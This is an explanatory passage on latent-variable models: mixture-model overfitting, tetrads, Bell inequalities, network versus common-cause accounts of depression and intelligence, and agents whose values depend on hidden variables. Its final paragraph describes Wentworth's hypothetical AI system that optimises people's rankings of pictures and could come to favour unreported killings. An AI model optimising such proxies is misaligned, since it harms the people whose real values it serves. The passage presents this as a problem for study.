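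With more data, the BIC can favour more components even when there is only one real group. Suppose the data come from one Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The log-likelihood of the best single bell curve is lower than that of the true distribution by about 0.072 per observation, or 72 for 1,000 observations. A second bell curve adds three parameters, for which the BIC subtracts about 10 from the log-likelihood, so the BIC favours adding the curve if it recovers about a seventh of the loss. Two curves with the same centre and different widths easily do that. A third recovers some of the remaining loss but needs more data to justify it, and the same is true of every further curve.

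Cai and colleagues observed this growth in simulations of up to 10,000 observations, even when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two bell curves. On gene data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model's estimate of the number of cell types matched the accepted number when they used 100 of the cells, but was too high when they used more.

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give numbers for how bad this gets. They simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 points, each from four groups that made up 44%, 30%, 25% and 1% of the data. With the right shape of component, a Dirichlet process mixture often gave too many clusters, but two methods of summarising its output into a single grouping recovered exactly four in all 50 data sets. (Another method gave 161 on one of them.)

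They then fitted models whose components couldn't represent a correlation within a group, a simplification many researchers make to save computing time. The summary that worked best now gave seven clusters in most cases. In the example they examined, four overlapping components together represented one real group. The model with a prior on the number of components often put nearly all its posterior probability on a single number, but that number varied from one data set to the next. This is worrying for anyone who reads posterior probabilities as degrees of belief.

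Chaumeny and colleagues stress that the results were often still interpretable because the large groups came out roughly right. In some applications, there may be no true number of groups. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contrasts those cases with recordings from several neurons at once, where there is a true number of neurons. Even there, nobody knows the exact shape of each neuron's signal.

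### Tetrads

Latent-variable models can also fail, and a model that could have failed gains more from fitting. The oldest test of this kind is Spearman's. Suppose one factor with variance 1 accounts for all the correlations among four tests, with weights λ₁ to λ₄. The covariance of tests i and j is then σᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ, so

σ₁₂σ₃₄ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄,

and σ₁₃σ₂₄ and σ₁₄σ₂₃ equal the same product. The differences between these products, such as σ₁₂σ₃₄ − σ₁₃σ₂₄, are called *tetrads*, and a single factor implies that they are all zero. The latent variable has dropped out, so a researcher can check the equations from the test scores alone.

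For example, weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give these correlations:

| Pairs of tests | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.56 and 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0.48 and 0.35 | 0.168 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.168 |

If the first two tests both involve vocabulary and the others don't, the correlation between the first two might be 0.66 instead of 0.56. The first product would then be 0.198, and one factor could not account for the results, however much data the researcher collected.

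Three tests give three covariances and three weights, which leaves no equation to check. The signs of the covariances can still rule out a single factor, because with one factor the product σ₁₂σ₁₃σ₂₃ equals (λ₁λ₂λ₃)², which can't be negative. If the clinic's first symptom tended to occur with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third tended to exclude each other, neither a single factor nor a single yes-or-no condition could explain the pattern.

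*A collection of probabilistic hidden variable theorems and counterexamples* gives an example with two variables. Without restrictions, a hidden variable always exists for them. If it must affect both in the same way, it exists only when their correlation is zero or positive. As with the two balls drawn from a bag, the covariance would have to equal a variance, which can't be negative.

Passing such a test is only moderate evidence that the variable exists. Coin tosses pass Spearman's test because all their covariances are zero. A model with two types of person passes it just as a model with one continuous factor does, because Bartholomew showed that the two imply the same covariances. Models in which the observed variables influence one another can sometimes pass as well. Zero tetrads are evidence against only the rival models that would have made them non-zero.

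### Hidden variables in quantum physics

Physicists have carried out a much more severe test of this kind. A source emits two particles in opposite directions, and an experimenter measures the *spin* of each along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. Each measurement has two possible results. Quantum mechanics predicts that the two results are always opposite when the experimenter measures both particles along the same direction. If we swap the labels on the second particle's results, the two results always agree when the measurement directions are the same, and agree with probability 1/4 when they differ.

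It is natural to suspect a common cause, some hidden state λ that the particles have carried since they separated. Suppes (1981), in *Some remarks on hidden variables and the ERP paradox*, states the two main assumptions:

- **Locality.** The result for one particle doesn't depend on the direction chosen for measuring the other.
- **Conditional independence.** Given λ and the chosen directions, the two results are independent. This is local independence again.

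The argument also needs λ to be unrelated to the experimenter's choice of directions.

When the directions match, the results always agree. If λ left either of them to chance, independence would make them differ now and then, so λ must determine both. Each pair of particles therefore carries three answers, X, Y and Z, one for each direction. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the three must be the same, and

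P(X = Y) + P(Y = Z) + P(X = Z) ≥ 1.

This is a *Bell inequality*, after the physicist John Bell. Quantum mechanics gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, so no such λ can reproduce its predictions.

Bell's first version of the argument assumed that the hidden variable determines the results. *Causal analysis of hidden variables* explains that Suppes and Zanotti later weakened this assumption to conditional independence, so that the argument also rules out hidden causes that only change the probabilities of the results.

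At first sight this contradicts the theorem that a hidden variable is always available. But the theorem requires a joint distribution, and here there isn't one. The experimenter measures each particle along one direction only, so she gets a separate table for each pair of directions, and no single table for X, Y and Z could produce all of them. Suppes and Zanotti work out when such a table exists. If each variable is +1 or −1 and averages zero, the averages of the three products must satisfy

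−1 ≤ E(XY) + E(YZ) + E(XZ) ≤ 1 + 2 × (the smallest of the three).

In the spin experiment, each average is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so their sum is −3/2, which is too low. The sum could never be this low in the clinic, because the doctor records all three symptoms for each patient.

Real detectors never give perfect agreement, so experimenters use a related inequality that doesn't require it. They have found violations since 1972, and in 2015 several groups each closed the main loopholes in a single experiment. A physicist who still wants hidden variables has to drop one of the assumptions. David Bohm's theory, for example, is nonlocal. So the experiments rule out latent variables that satisfy all the assumptions. They could do so because the assumptions specified what λ could and could not affect.

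### From good predictions to truth

Realists often argue that a simple model which keeps predicting well is probably true, or nearly so, because its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. A Bayesian can write this as

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)],

where T says that the model is true and E that it predicts well. The first factor on the right is large if false models seldom predict well. Simplicity comes in through the marginal likelihood, which favours a simple model if its predictions come out right.

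The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends on the prior, which here is the share of proposed models that are true. Suppose a true model predicts well with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05. If half of proposed models are true, a model that predicts well is true with probability 0.95. If only one in a hundred is true, that probability falls to 0.16, and most models that predict well are false. Nobody knows the actual share, so the argument from good prediction to truth has to assume it.

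It also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. In the simulations with the wrong component shape, none of the candidates was true, but the posterior still concentrated on a particular number of groups.

The doctor faces a further difficulty. One of her rivals holds that the symptoms follow exactly the table that D implies, although D doesn't exist. The two hypotheses give every set of files the same probability, so the ratio between them never changes. This doesn't make the files useless. Suppose she starts with these made-up priors:

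| Hypothesis | Before the files | After the files | After a blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D exists and produces the table | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| The same table, without D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Some other table | 0.60 | about 0 | about 0 |

The files raise her probability for D from 0.30 to 0.75 by ruling out the other tables. She still thinks D is three times as probable as its imitator, as she did before reading them. Someone who started with those two priors swapped would end at 0.25 for D after reading the same files.

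The last column shows how a new kind of observation can help. Suppose the clinic develops a blood test and finds that 89% of patients with three symptoms test positive, compared with 11% of patients with none. If the result depends on D alone, the positive rate in each group must be an average of the rates with and without D, weighted by the probability of D in that group. The two known rates then determine the other two, which are 74% for patients with two symptoms and 26% for patients with one.

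Suppose the doctor gives a probability of 0.5 to both rates falling within five percentage points of these values, since the blood might also respond to other things. Her rival's hypothesis concerns only symptoms. If he expects the rate to rise with the number of symptoms but has no view about how, he should give the same outcome a probability of about 0.03. If both rates do fall that close, the odds for D rise from 3 to 1 to about 45 to 1.

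The rival could now add to his hypothesis that blood tests also behave as if D existed, but adding this afterwards doesn't help him. It was one of many things he might have said about blood, and the 0.03 already includes whatever probability he gave it beforehand.

In 1846 Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unseen planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. He used much the same reasoning to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, from irregularities in the orbit of Mercury. Both proposed planets accounted for the irregularities, so nobody could have told from the fit to those orbits which one was real. Astronomers could find out with a telescope, because a planet should also reflect light.

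The method therefore favours D only if the doctor says what else D would affect, and only against hypotheses that did not predict the same results. Suppose someone held from the beginning that everything, including blood tests and any test invented later, will turn out as if D existed. He would also have predicted 74% and 26%, so the patients' results don't change the odds between his hypothesis and the doctor's.

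## Depression and general intelligence as common causes or as networks

The doctor's rival has declined to believe in D, but he hasn't explained why the three symptoms should occur together if no condition produces them. Psychologists have developed such an explanation for depression and for general intelligence, two of the best-known latent variables in their field. In their *network models*, the observed variables influence one another directly, without a latent variable. The traditional *common-cause model* instead attributes the correlations to one latent variable.

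### Depression

According to the common-cause account, depression is a hidden condition that produces low mood, poor sleep, fatigue and the other symptoms. If depression accounts for the whole correlation between two symptoms, neither of them affects the other.

*Comorbidity* (Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues, 2010) argued that it is implausible that symptoms occur together only because they share a common cause. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists sleep disturbances and fatigue as symptoms of depression, and people who don't sleep get tired. The symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder include chronic worry and difficulty concentrating, and it is hard to concentrate while worrying.

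They propose that a disorder is a cluster of symptoms that cause one another. Fatigue may lead to poor concentration, which leads to worry and thoughts of inferiority, which lead to sleepless nights and more fatigue. The symptoms don't measure the disorder but are parts of it. (By a "direct" relation they mean one that isn't just a by-product of the disorder. Sleep loss still causes fatigue by way of bodily processes that nobody would call symptoms.)

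Cramer and colleagues wrote mainly about comorbidity, or having more than one disorder. About 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder are also diagnosed with another. A common-cause theorist would usually explain this by a correlation between two hidden conditions. Cramer and colleagues instead point to "bridge symptoms" that belong to both disorders. For example, sleep problems are a symptom of both generalized anxiety and depression. Worry could disrupt a person's sleep, and poor sleep could then lower their mood.

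Borsboom (2017) developed this into a general theory in *A network theory of mental disorders*. According to the theory, a person has a disorder when her symptoms have settled into a stable state in which they keep one another going.

### General intelligence

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*, and since Spearman many have explained it by a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, which influences performance on every test. They have tried to identify *g* with mental speed, working memory, brain size and other things, but none of these proposals is generally accepted.

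In 2006 *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, suggested that scores on different mental tests may be correlated without a single common cause. If biologists found that small lakes with better water quality also tended to have healthier plants and fish, they wouldn't have to look for a hidden lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem support each other. The parts of a mind may do so too. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies help her use her memory more efficiently.

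They call this *mutualism* and model it with equations that biologists use for populations. Let xᵢ be a person's level on cognitive process i. It changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other processes. The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a limit Kᵢ. The constant aᵢ sets the speed. The second term is the help that process i gets from the others, and Mᵢⱼ says how much process j helps. The speeds and limits differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone.

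Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

So each process ends at its own limit plus whatever help it gets. The speeds and starting levels have dropped out.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen processes each. The limits were independent, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without any help between processes, the final levels were uncorrelated. With every Mᵢⱼ set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a model with one common factor fitted well. A third simulation had no mutual help but used correlated limits, as a believer in g would expect, and produced almost the same pattern.

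We can check the mutualism result by hand. Solving the sixteen equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen limits)/1.05,

and the correlation between any two levels is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51. A one-factor model with equal weights implies exactly the same covariances.

The two accounts differ on what high scorers have in common. Suppose a woman's limits are 4 for four memory processes and 3 for everything else. Her memory processes reach 13.7 and her others reach 12.8, compared with 12 for a person whose limits are all 3, so she is more than one standard deviation above average even on tasks for which her limits are ordinary. A woman whose four high limits were for language instead would have the same total score. The g account implies that the two women have the same amount of g, while under mutualism they need not share any particular strength.

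Mutualism doesn't always produce the pattern of correlations expected from g. Suppose four processes form a circle, and each receives help of 0.2 from each of its two neighbours and none from the process opposite. Neighbours then have a correlation of 0.43 and opposite processes 0.24. Spearman's products, which would be equal if there were a single factor, are 0.18, 0.06 and 0.18. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a circular model isn't equivalent to any factor model. In real test batteries, groups of tests have their own factors, and those factors are correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues also reproduced this structure, by dividing the processes into four groups and making help stronger within a group (0.08) than between groups (0.02).

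Their model has no g. They describe it as having no latent variables, but its sixteen limits are latent variables by Bollen's definition. Nobody observes the limits, and two people with the same score today could have different limits if one of them is still growing.

### The same table from a network

A network is a third explanation for the clinic's table, alongside a condition that is present or absent and a severity that comes in degrees.

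Write xᵢ = +1 if symptom i is present and −1 if it is absent. The product of two symptoms is then +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. Let every pair be linked with the same strength J:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1/Z) exp[J(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a simple case of the *Ising model*, which physicists invented to describe magnets, where each particle tends to line up with its neighbours. As Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, explain, the general version also has a number for each variable that makes it more or less likely to be present. Here those numbers are zero, because each symptom has an overall probability of 0.5.

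1. In 111 and 000 all three pairs match, so the exponential is e^(3J).
2. In each mixed pattern one pair matches and two don't, so it is e^(−J).
3. The ratio of the two is e^(4J). In the clinic's table it is 0.26/0.08 = 3.25, so J must be ln(3.25)/4, or about 0.295.
4. Two patterns have the larger probability and six have the smaller one. They add up to 1, so the ratio fixes them at 0.26 and 0.08.

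The network therefore gives exactly the same table as the model with D, without a condition of any kind.

Recording a fourth symptom of the same sort would make the two models' predictions differ slightly. The model with D predicts that 15.4% of patients would have exactly two of the four symptoms, while the best-fitting network with equal links predicts 18.3%. A thousand patient records would usually be enough to tell the models apart.

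But that would rule out only the network or a *yes-or-no* condition. A network with equal positive links always has a statistically equivalent model with a continuous latent variable, however many symptoms there are. The proof uses an integral that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnets in the 1960s. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) explains how the integral connects such networks to models of psychological tests, a link Marsman and others had published in 2015.

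Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each xᵢ² is 1, so s² is 3 plus twice the sum of the three products, and the network's probabilities are proportional to exp(Js²/2). The integral is

exp(Js²/2) = (1/√(2πJ)) ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/(2J)) dθ.

To check it, complete the square in θ, which leaves an ordinary bell curve centred on Js. The point of the manoeuvre is that s² ties the symptoms together, whereas exp(sθ) is just e^(x₁θ) × e^(x₂θ) × e^(x₃θ), with a separate factor for each symptom. Given θ, then, the symptoms are independent, and

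P(symptom present | θ) = e^θ/(e^θ + e^(−θ)).

This is the Rasch model from the previous section, with equally difficult questions and an ability of 2θ. If θ is 0.693, each symptom has probability 0.8, and if θ is −0.693, each has probability 0.2. So the model with D is the special case in which θ takes only those two values. In the network's version, θ can be any number, and its distribution has a single broad peak.

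The hump's shape is a little suspicious because it depends on the number of symptoms. With three symptoms, the hump is proportional to e^(−θ²/(2J)) × (e^θ + e^(−θ))³. If a fourth symptom joins the network with links of the same strength, the exponent 3 becomes 4 and the standard deviation of θ rises from 0.86 to 1.06. A disease shouldn't become more variable because it has one more effect, so θ behaves here more like a summary of the network than like a cause. The table for a fixed set of symptoms doesn't show this.

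Networks with unequal or missing links also have equivalent latent variable models, but these may need several latent variables. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of a chain in which the first variable is linked to the second and the second to the third. The equivalent model has two latent traits, one for the tendency of all three variables to agree and one for a contrast between the first and the third.

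*Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) shows that the same distribution can also arise from a third causal structure, in which the variables jointly influence a common effect and we look only at cases with a particular value of that effect. Suppose the three symptoms are independent in the town, and everyone with all or none of them comes to the clinic, but only 31% of the people with one or two do. The clinic's files will then contain the usual table. It is hard to see why everyone without symptoms would visit a doctor, but the example shows that correlated symptoms needn't have any causal connection. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) still organises the field around these causal readings.

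The equations don't determine whether depression and general intelligence are common causes or networks. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, the causal interpretation of a latent variable isn't one of the statistical model's axioms, though it is a sensible reason for using the model.

### Removing one symptom

The accounts do differ about interventions. Suppose the clinic gives every patient the pill that reliably removes the first symptom and does nothing else.

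If D produces the symptoms, the pill has no effect on the other two. Half the patients still have D, and each of those two symptoms still has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

For the network we need an assumption about what happens over time. The natural one is that the symptoms keep adjusting to one another. Now and then a symptom comes up for change, and is then present with a probability that depends on the other two:

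P(symptom present | the others) = 1/(1 + e^(−2J × the sum of the other two)).

With J = 0.295, this probability is 0.765 if both other symptoms are present, 0.5 if one is, and 0.235 if neither is. Without outside intervention, a network that follows this rule eventually produces the proportions in the clinic's table.

The pill holds the first symptom at −1. The second symptom is then present with probability 0.5 if the third is present and 0.235 if it isn't. Both start at 0.5, so when the second symptom adjusts, its probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.235 = 0.37. The third then adjusts to the second and falls to 0.33. After another round or two both settle at 0.32, which is the solution of

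p = 0.5p + 0.235(1 − p).

Under both accounts, 0.32 is also the probability of the second symptom among untreated patients who happen to lack the first. In the network, it makes no difference in the end whether the first symptom is absent by chance or because of a pill, but this matters in the common-cause model because only a chance absence is evidence about D.

A trial with about 115 patients on the pill and 115 on a placebo would have an 80% chance of detecting this with a statistically significant result if the true probabilities were 0.32 and 0.5. *Network-based methods for psychometric data of eating disorders* defines the links in a symptom network the same way, with one symptom causing another if some possible intervention on the first would change the probability of the second.

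Testing whether symptoms cause one another requires a treatment that removes one symptom and does little else, and such treatments are hard to find. Cramer and colleagues note that some successful treatments already target links between symptoms. Exposure therapy, for instance, repeatedly presents a feared object until the patient stops responding to it with fear. Trials of therapy for insomnia have often found that patients' mood improves as well, as a network theorist would expect. But a course of therapy also gives people a routine, some attention and a reason for hope, any of which might act on depression itself, so the trials are weaker evidence that better sleep improved their mood.

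Even a trial with a perfect pill would test only whether symptoms have effects, not whether the hidden condition D exists. If the other symptoms became rarer, the strict common-cause model would be wrong, since it rules out effects between symptoms. But D might still exist. It could produce all three symptoms while the first also made the second worse, or lack of sleep could in turn affect D. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010), a reply to Cramer and colleagues, recommends adding latent causes to the network.

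The same equations explain why a disorder might outlast whatever set it off. If a number τ represents stress, which pushes every symptom in the same direction, the exponent becomes −2(τ + J × the sum of the other two). With J = 1, which makes the links stronger than the clinic's, stress has to rise to 2 before someone without symptoms has an even chance of developing any given one. Once she has all three, stress has to fall to −2 before any given one has an even chance of going away. *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change* calls this gap *hysteresis* and predicts it only in strongly connected networks. The gap is much smaller in the clinic's network, where the two thresholds are 0.59 and −0.59.

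Hysteresis is an attractive explanation of why people can stay depressed long after a bereavement or a divorce. It doesn't favour networks over common causes, though, because a hidden condition might also be easier to start than to stop.

For intelligence, disappointing results from a small training study are compatible with both mutualism and a common cause, g. In the simulated example of mutualism, training that raised one process's limit by 1 would raise that process by 1.14 (1.7 standard deviations) and each of the others by only 0.19 (0.28 standard deviations). Van der Maas and colleagues warn that training mental speed or working memory may not raise general intelligence, however strongly these correlate with it. A believer in g could expect the same, on the grounds that training a single skill does not change g.

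Brain damage is harder for mutualism to explain, because it sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the others intact. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the abilities depended on one another while they developed and needn't do so afterwards. That is reasonable, but their equation doesn't include this change. If one of the sixteen processes dropped to zero and the equation still held, the other fifteen would fall from 12 to 10, or about three standard deviations.

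### Differences between people and changes within one person

The clinic's table has one row of data per patient and describes how patients differ from one another on the day they visit. Readers can easily mistake it for a description of what goes on inside each patient.

Suppose first that D is permanent, and that symptoms come and go from week to week, independently given D. A patient with D has all three symptoms in 51% of weeks, and a patient without D has all three in fewer than 1%. Within either patient the symptoms are uncorrelated over time, so a week with the first symptom is no more likely than any other to include the second.

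Now suppose that every patient has the network instead. Each patient moves through all eight symptom patterns and has all three symptoms in 26% of weeks. Within each patient, any two symptoms have a correlation of 0.36 over time. In the long run the patients are all alike, and they differ only in which pattern they have when they visit.

| | Permanent D | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two symptoms, across patients on one day | 0.36 | 0.36 |
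| Correlation between two symptoms, within one patient over time | 0 | 0.36 |
| Weeks with all three symptoms | 51% with D, 0.8% without | 26% for everyone |

A clinic that sees each patient once can't tell the network from permanent D. Only the network is *ergodic*, meaning that statistics for one person over time match those for many people at one time. *Investigating the Structure of the French WISC–V (WISC–VFR) for Five Age Groups* credits Peter Molenaar with making psychologists aware of ergodicity.

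The mismatch can also go in the other direction. In the simulation without mutual help, the sixteen processes are uncorrelated across adults. But within any one child they all rise from near zero to about 3, so they are strongly correlated over childhood even though none influences another.

A factor such as g may therefore describe differences between people well but describe any one person badly. Of the two women with the same total score, for example, one had strong memory processes and the other had strong language processes. Finding that one factor accounts for the correlations in a population doesn't show that each person has something in them that would raise all their scores if it increased.

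Network theorists face the same gap. Borsboom's theory is about symptoms that affect each other within a person, but a network estimated from a survey describes differences between respondents. Hood and Lovett (2010) made this point early, in *Network models of psychopathology and comorbidity*. They argued that if people's networks differ in structure, researchers have to study each person separately, which has its own difficulties.

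Some researchers now do that by asking one person about her symptoms many times and estimating a network for her alone. *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory* examines how such a network relates to network theory's claim that a person's network reflects her tendency to develop a disorder, and warns against confusing the theory with the statistics. Researchers can estimate a network without assuming that symptoms influence each other, just as they can estimate a latent variable without assuming a common cause.

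Following people over time would rule out a permanent D if each person's symptoms were correlated from week to week, but it would not rule out a D that comes and goes. Depression usually comes in episodes, and all the symptoms would be more frequent during an episode, so they would also be correlated within a patient. Checking which symptom came first doesn't help much. A bad night may predict low mood the next day because it caused the low mood, or because an episode had begun and affected sleep first.

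### How good the evidence is

Much of the published evidence comes from fitting models to survey data, and a good part of it can't distinguish the common-cause account from the network account, even in principle.

Cramer and colleagues tested their bridge model on symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety from the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a large American survey. They compared three models by the Akaike information criterion. Like BIC, it rewards fit and penalises parameters, and lower scores are better. Adding pairwise links between symptoms within each disorder improved the score by 178 over a model with independent symptoms. Adding three-way interactions then worsened it by 347.

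They conclude only that their hypothesis is "not a priori wrong". None of the three models contained a latent variable. The clinic's table would have led to the same choice even if D had produced every symptom, because links between pairs describe the table exactly.

In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) drew a network from the diagnostic manual, linking symptoms that appear in the same disorder. About half of the symptoms were connected, and the distance between two disorders in the network predicted how often people have both. Their simulations of depression and generalized anxiety also reproduced population statistics for the two disorders. A network can therefore produce realistic numbers, but presumably so can a model with two correlated conditions that share some symptoms.

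The survey data came mostly from healthy people. Courtney Beard, Alex Millner and colleagues later estimated a network of depression and anxiety symptoms in a large clinical sample and looked at how it changed over eight days. Fried reports in *New network paper on comorbidity between mood and anxiety disorders* that the symptoms of the two disorders formed somewhat separate clusters. Two common causes would also tend to produce two clusters.

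The links in that study were *partial correlations*, meaning the correlation that remains between two symptoms after allowing for all the others. Such a link need not be a direct influence, though people easily read it as one. The clinic's symptoms have partial correlations of 0.36/1.36 = 0.26 even when D is their only cause.

A missing link between two symptoms is more informative. Epskamp and colleagues point out that if one latent variable influences a set of symptoms, some association remains between any two of them after controlling for the others, so every pair should be linked. If worry and low mood were unrelated among people who sleep equally well, they couldn't both be effects of one hidden condition, at least in the simple model.

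The links that a common cause produces between symptoms get weaker as the number of symptoms grows. With twenty symptoms like the clinic's, each partial correlation would be only 0.05. In a sample of 1,000 people the margin of error is larger than that, and the usual software sets links to zero if they are too small to estimate reliably. A researcher could easily get a network with many missing links even though D had produced all the correlations.

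Whichever account is right, leaving people out of the data can also distort the estimates. Survey interviewers may skip the remaining questions for anyone who reports none of the main symptoms, and researchers may then drop people with incomplete answers. If the clinic discarded every patient without symptoms, the correlation between any two symptoms would fall from 0.36 to 0.01. In *A Note on Ising Network Analysis with Missing Data*, Zhang and Chen (2024) warn that dropping incomplete cases can substantially bias a network, and propose repeatedly filling in the missing answers from the model instead.

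Psychologists have also argued since 2017 about whether symptom networks replicate from one sample to the next. One side proposed a way to check whether an estimated network was due to chance. *Investigating the utility of fixed-margin sampling in network psychometrics* concludes that the method is unsuitable for this, which leaves the original worry about replication unchanged.

The best way to test these accounts of intelligence is to follow children as they grow. Mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in vocabulary will later gain more in reasoning, and vice versa. A fixed g gives no particular reason to expect this once we account for each child's starting level. Developmental psychologists have found this pattern in adolescents, which is some of the more direct support for mutualism, although a third factor such as good schooling might drive both gains.

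Van der Maas and colleagues also cite a 1949 study in which test performance during the first three years of life was essentially uncorrelated with performance at eighteen. Their model explains this because starting levels and growth speeds do not affect a person's final level. The study is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, since tests for infants may measure different things from tests given at eighteen.

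A strong general factor in infancy would count against mutualism, the network account of intelligence, and so would a single measurable variable that correlated perfectly with g. Nobody has found such a variable, despite a long search. The search for a biological common cause of mental disorders has gone no better, and *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* finds little empirical support for the view that one exists. These failures should lower one's confidence in common causes somewhat. How much depends on how likely one thinks the searches were to succeed if common causes exist, and a common cause might not be a single biological quantity.

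The network account also has a gap, which Wendy Johnson and Penke (2010) pointed out in a reply to Cramer and colleagues. They welcomed the approach but argued that networks alone don't explain how a disorder arises. Two people may lose the same amount of sleep, and only one of them becomes depressed. A network theorist will say that her symptoms are more strongly linked, or that her thresholds are lower. That may be right, but the strength of a link, like D, is not a symptom. Two patients with the same symptoms today could differ in link strength, so by Demski's definition it is an extra fact about them.

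The two accounts therefore disagree mostly about which hidden facts exist. In a common-cause model, "depression" names one of them. In a network model, the hidden facts are the strengths of many separate links, and "depression" names a state of the symptoms, which a doctor could in principle identify from a complete record of how they behave. If a patient permanently recovered from every symptom, she might still have depression according to the common-cause account. According to the network account, she would no longer have it, though she could still be vulnerable to it.

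## Agents whose values depend on latent variables

Suppose a patient has permanently lost every symptom of depression. She needs to know whether the common-cause account or the network account is right only if she wanted to be rid of depression itself, rather than just to sleep, concentrate and feel better.

Decision theorists describe what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For each action, a Bayesian agent multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability given that action, and adds up the results to get the action's *expected utility*. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

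### When the latent variable drops out

Take an agent whose utility U depends only on what it can observe. Write o for the observed outcome, d for the value of the latent variable and a for the action. The expected utility of a is

Σₒ Σ_d P(o, d | a) U(o) = Σₒ P(o | a) U(o).

U(o) does not depend on d, so the latent variable sums out of the expected utility. If two models give every action the same probabilities for the observed outcomes, they also give it the same expected utility, so the same action is best under both. For example, an insurer that pays a fixed sum for every patient with all three symptoms needs only the probability of that outcome, 0.26. It will set the same premium whether that number comes from a model with D, a model with graded severity or a network model.

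The models have to make the same predictions about every available action, not only about untreated patients. The model with D and the network give the same table for untreated patients but different predictions for the pill that removes the first symptom. If D produces the symptoms, the pill lowers the average number of symptoms per patient by 0.5. In the network, it lowers the average by 0.86, because the other two symptoms also become rarer. A doctor who thinks the pill's side effects are as bad as 0.7 symptoms should prescribe it only if she believes the network.

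New evidence can also lead doctors who use different models to different decisions. Suppose a patient has the first two symptoms and nobody has recorded the third. A medicine would prevent the third symptom, and its side effects are half as bad as the symptom. The third symptom has probability 0.765, so the medicine is worth giving. The patient then tests negative on a new, perfect test for D. A doctor who uses the model with D lowers the probability to 0.2 and withholds the medicine. A doctor whose model contains only symptoms, and who sees no reason to connect them with the test, still gives it.

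In these cases the doctors disagree about something observable, so enough data would show which was right. But if utility depends on D itself, two agents can agree about every observation and still choose differently.

### A drug for the symptoms and a therapy for the condition

Suppose one drug removes all three symptoms and leaves D alone. A therapy removes D, after which each symptom has probability 0.2. (We assume here that D causes the symptoms.)

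| | Expected symptoms | Probability of D | Gain in symptoms | Gain in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Drug | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Therapy | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent that minimises symptoms chooses the drug, while an agent with the same beliefs that minimises D chooses the therapy. Most patients presumably care about both. If having D is as bad as having w symptoms, the therapy gains 0.9 + 0.5w, so it beats the drug when w is more than 1.2.

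Minimising D is also different from minimising an *estimate* of D. Suppose a hospital manager pays the clinic a bonus for lowering its patients' average probability of D, which she calculates from their recorded symptoms using the table for untreated patients. Without treatment, the average is 0.5. The therapy lowers it only to 0.17, because some patients without D still have symptoms. The drug lowers it to 0.015, because every patient now shows 000. The clinic earns its largest bonus from the drug, which does nothing to D. A Bayesian who knew which patients had taken the drug wouldn't use the untreated patients' table for them.

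### Wentworth's argument about human values

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people are much more like the agent that minimises D than the one that minimises symptoms. For example, a person may hope that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. More data of the same kind wouldn't always help, since a smile and a fixed grimace can look alike. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

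*How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, a 2024 post, adds the example of wanting one's spouse to be happy rather than to look happy. An agent that wanted its spouse to look happy would have a utility function over its own observations.

The inputs to a person's values seem to be high-level variables in her own model of the world. Wentworth points out that people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and that they care about trees and people rather than molecules. This counts against the view that the inputs are simply physical facts, which exist whether or not we observe them. Yet she wants the variables in her model to *really* have certain values.

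He illustrates the danger of settling for estimates with an AI system that shows people pictures from possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves. They usually learn of mass killings from the news, so the system may infer that they prefer killings that go unreported. The clinic's bonus scheme fails in the same way.

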